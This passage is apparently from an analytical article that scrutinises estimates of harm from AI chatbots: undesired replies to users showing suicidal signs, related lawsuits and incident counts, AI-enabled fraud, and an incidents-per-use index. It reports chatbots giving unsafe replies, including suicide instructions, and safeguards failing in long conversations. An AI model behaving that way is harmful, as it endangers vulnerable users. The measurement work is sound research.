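Self-harm counts as mitigating, even though the number of undesired responses grew. Because exposure tripled, the rate would have had to fall from 60% to 20% to keep that number at 2.4 million.

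To allow for error, the researchers treat exposure and undesired responses in each year as uncertain by some factor. With a factor of two, for example, an estimate of 4 million would have a 95% range from 2 million to 8 million. They draw all four numbers at random many times and classify each draw. A draw is unclassifiable if either trend is smaller than about 5%. Of the draws, 58.6% are mitigating, 31.6% are unclassifiable and 9.8% are escalating.

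The 31.6% is mostly a penalty for disagreement among the draws, not the share of draws with a flat trend. For each trend, the researchers take the difference between the share of draws in which it rises and the share in which it falls. They multiply the two differences and cap the combined weight of the four trajectories at the product. Receding and concentrating get no weight, so exposure must have risen in practically every draw. From this we can infer that about 82% of the draws were mitigating, 14% escalating and 4% flat. The difference between 82% and 14% is 68%, and dividing that in the ratio of 82 to 14 gives the published figures.

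The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score. The researchers' assumptions imply a chance of about 82% that exposure rose while the rate fell. They also imply a very wide 95% range for the 2025 rate, roughly 0.2 to 1.7 times the 2024 rate.

Neither percentage is more reliable than the uncertainty factors behind it, which the analyst chooses by judgement. The simulation also draws the four numbers independently, although an error in the number of users would change exposure and undesired responses in the same proportion and leave the rate unchanged. Drawing them independently probably overstates the uncertainty in the rate if the response shares are right, which the simulation cannot check.

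### Millions of replies, a handful of cases

Mengesha and colleagues found six entries about individual people in the AI Incident Database for 2025, or about one for every 670,000 of the estimated undesired responses.

Most of this gap exists because the estimate includes all bad replies, most of which probably led to no injury, while the databases record only the few cases in which serious harm occurred and a reporter learned of it. After a suicide, somebody also has to search the person's phone or account before anyone can suspect that a chatbot played a part.

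Cases also take a long time to become public. BOOM's *The AI Chatbot Death Toll Is Mounting* describes seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI on one day in November 2025, four over suicides and three over severe psychological breakdowns. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*, a California court has since combined a number of such cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that many law firms now advertise for clients in these cases. The number of known cases from 2025 will therefore probably grow for years, partly because lawyers are looking for them.

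Composite entries add to the uncertainty. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), for example, covers several lawsuits and reports of suicides, delusions and psychosis. The software that Mengesha and colleagues used to find matching entries seems adequate. On the chatbot question, it agreed with human raters (average kappa of 0.81) at least as well as they agreed with one another (0.68), though only a few raters took part. But there are too few entries to estimate a trend under the researchers' own rule, which requires at least three full matches in each period. The AI Incident Database had two for 2024.

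They therefore use the databases only as a lower bound. This makes no difference here because even the upper figure the software extracted for 2025, about 110,000, is far below 4 million.

### Testing the estimate

#### Users and conversations

The figure of 243 million weekly users seems too high to be a count of distinct people. The Pew survey of February 2026 found that 49% of US adults used chatbots, which is about 130 million people, and adding teenagers would still leave the total far below 243 million. A likely explanation is that the figure counts people once for each product they use. The researchers also give ChatGPT roughly 60% of the market, while PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, put its share of generative AI traffic at about 71% around the end of 2025. If the researchers scaled up the total from ChatGPT's users, the higher share would reduce it to about 205 million.

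The units also differ. The question is about conversations, but OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users in a week, so the 12 million are user-weeks. If the people affected showed such signs in an average of four weeks in 2025, the 12 million would correspond to 3 million people. The question also covers anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts, surely a larger group than those who show explicit signs of planning.

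A share of replies isn't the same as a share of user-weeks either. If a person gets seven replies about suicide in a week and each has an independent 8% chance of being undesired, the chance of at least one undesired reply is 44%. One person can easily get both good and bad replies. Adam Raine was a teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. In its answer to their lawsuit, quoted by AEI, OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show what effect the other replies had. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company is still working to make its safeguards hold up in long conversations. An average share of bad replies can hide failures in those conversations.

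#### Test failures used as everyday failures

The response shares are the weakest part of the calculation, because they come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. OpenAI warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". If ordinary conversations produced undesired responses a tenth as often as the tests, the total for 2025 would be 400,000 instead of 4 million, but the rate would still fall by the same proportion.

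But difficult tests can also distort the fall. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company built such tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 10% of conversations, but not the same ones. A test containing only the old model's failures would show a failure rate of 100% for the old model and a much lower rate for the new one, although neither is safer. OpenAI's estimate of a 65% fall in live use between August and October 2025 should avoid this problem. It covers only the step from 20% to 8%, though, and most of the fall in the annual rate depends on the earlier step from 60% to 20%.

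Other results from OpenAI suggest smaller improvements. In two automated self-harm tests reported in the addendum, unsafe replies fell between the August and October versions of GPT-5, from 12.6% to 6.7% for suicidal intent and from 19.5% to 11.0% for requests for instructions. Both are reductions of less than half, whereas going from 20% to 8% is a reduction of 60%. OpenAI's clinicians found a 52% reduction between GPT-4o and the October model, whereas going from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%.

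#### One company's rates for every chatbot

The estimate applies OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, including companion apps such as Character.AI, whose maker another family sued in 2024 after their 14-year-old son died. Different chatbots attract different users and have different safeguards, and there is no good reason to think they all improved when OpenAI updated GPT-5.

The table shows how the result changes if one assumption is different.

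| Assumption | Undesired responses, 2024 | Undesired responses, 2025 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.4 million | 4 million | 60% to 33% |
| Other companies (40% of use) stay at 60% | 2.4 million | 5.3 million | 60% to 44% |
| October model 52% better than GPT-4o, August model halfway | 2.4 million | 5.6 million | 60% to 47% |
| Ordinary conversations a tenth as risky as tests | 0.24 million | 0.4 million | 6% to 3.3% |

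The rate falls in every row, so its direction is more certain than its level. The direction could still be wrong if the tests exaggerated the progress made in August 2025. The classification also depends on the choice of sources. One version of the paper, which used database entries for harm and survey data for exposure, classified the self-harm case as escalating.

### From bad replies to suicide attempts

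To estimate injuries from the number of undesired responses, an analyst needs the probability that such a response leads to a suicide attempt that would not otherwise have happened. Nobody has measured this probability. As an illustration, if it were between one in a million and one in 10,000, the 4 million undesired responses in 2025 would have led to between 4 and 400 extra attempts.

The recorded cases are a weak check on this range. If the true number were 4, the models could have caused only a few of the deaths and injuries that families blame on them. That is possible, since the courts have not yet decided these cases and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. If the number were 400, the databases would be missing nearly all of the cases, which is also possible. Either end of the range could easily be wrong, because the two probabilities used to calculate it are invented.

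Measuring the effect directly would be extremely difficult. Suppose that 1% of people who show signs of suicidal planning attempt suicide within a month, and that an undesired response from a chatbot raises this to 1.01%, or one more person in every 10,000. A study would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the total estimated exposure for 2025. Researchers could learn more by studying people who had very long conversations with a chatbot, because any effect on them is probably much larger.

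Several other terms are missing from the calculation:

- The severity of the response. Failing to mention a crisis line and giving instructions for suicide both count as undesired, but they are unlikely to be equally dangerous.
- The number of people. If a few users receive most of the bad replies, a constant probability per reply will misstate the total.
- The outcome of each attempt, without which nobody can convert attempts into DALYs.
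- Harm without explicit warning signs, and harm to the people left behind.
- Attempts that chatbots prevented.

The last of these could turn the estimated net harm into a net benefit. In the published estimate, about 8 million of the 12 million responses in 2025 were acceptable. Acceptable responses aren't necessarily helpful, but if they prevented attempts at the same rate that undesired responses caused them, chatbots would have prevented twice as many attempts as they caused that year. In 2024, with 2.4 million undesired responses and 1.6 million acceptable ones, the same assumption would give a net increase in attempts.

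### Cyberattacks and fraud

Even this flawed estimate of self-harm is possible only because the chatbot company can observe both the exposure and the chatbot's reply. For crimes, the victim sees the harm and the criminal knows how many attempts failed, but often neither knows or discloses what part AI played.

#### Attacks on financial companies

Mengesha and colleagues asked how many financial companies with at least 1,000 employees suffer AI-enabled cyberattacks each year. There are roughly 1,500 to 2,500 such companies, but to measure exposure the researchers need the number of attacks, including failed and undetected ones. In the data on harm, breaches fell at large organisations but rose by about 40% across the financial sector as a whole. The researchers assume that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use AI in some way, so separating AI-enabled attacks from the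 rest would not help much. They declined to classify the trend.

#### Deepfake investment scams

The data on harm are better for investment fraud. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of it in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints, with losses of $632 million, mentioned AI. The researchers suspect that the true number involving AI is much higher, because about 62,000 of the complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media.

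The estimate of about 1.24 million victims in 2025 comes from multiplying the complaints by about 20, based on Anderson's complaint rate of 4.8%. Starting from only the 4,400 complaints that mention AI would give about 92,000 victims, so the estimate changes by a factor of 13 depending on which complaints are counted as involving deepfakes. The multiplier may also be too low, because Anderson's rate covers complaints to many bodies besides the FBI.

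The classification depends on the denominator. In one version of the case, the researchers used the 249 million American adults who can be reached online. That number barely changes, so they classified the rising harm as escalating. In another version, they wanted to use the number of scam attempts, which nobody records. Security companies report steep increases in deepfake attempts, and the researchers think it more likely than not that attempts grew faster than losses. That would make the harm mitigating, but they considered the evidence too poor to classify it.

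#### Cloned voices

Entries matching voice-clone fraud in the AI Incident Database rose from 11 in 2022–23 to 101 in 2024–25. Reported losses from impostor scams of all kinds rose by only 9.3% between 2023 and 2024, and the FBI recorded about $5 million in losses for 2025 in its first count of fake family emergencies involving AI. Much of the ninefold rise in entries could therefore reflect press attention.

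The researchers used the number of adults with a phone, roughly 257 million, as the exposure and classified the trend as escalating. Since nearly everyone has had a phone for years, this denominator does not measure how many people received a fraudulent call. The method is also inconsistent, because the simple grid treats flat exposure with a rising rate as escalating, while the simulation treats any draw with a flat trend as unclassifiable.

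### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues took a broader approach in their July 2026 insurance report. They compared all reported incidents involving advanced AI with a measure of total use, hoping for a statistic like deaths per mile driven in road safety.

Their incident index averages four series: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. Their usage index averages five series, including ChatGPT and Gemini users, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts double. Each series starts at 1 in 2023, or in its first year with data. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of the 2023 level (3.77 / 19.26).

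The researchers repeated the calculation without each series and each pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception omitted both the public incidents and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, which are mostly missing for 2023. This is good evidence that no single series produced the fall, but it can't show that any of the series measures harm.

Several of these figures clearly measure something other than harm or reliance on AI. The company disclosures include banned accounts and removed content, which may be harm that a company prevented, and they rise when it invests in detection. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers as well as injuries. Measured use can also grow without people relying on AI any more than before, because newer models process far more text for each question and Google runs AI on ordinary searches. Public incidents roughly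 doubled while business spending grew 25-fold, but a company that spends 25 times as much doesn't necessarily create 25 times as many opportunities for harm.

The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection could be hiding a larger fall in harm, but the data aren't enough to confirm this.

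The index and the self-harm estimate both point to a falling rate. Their agreement only modestly supports either one, because both use OpenAI's data and neither counts injuries. The index also gives every incident the same weight, so it could keep falling while the worst incidents became more severe. Trout and colleagues fear this is happening.
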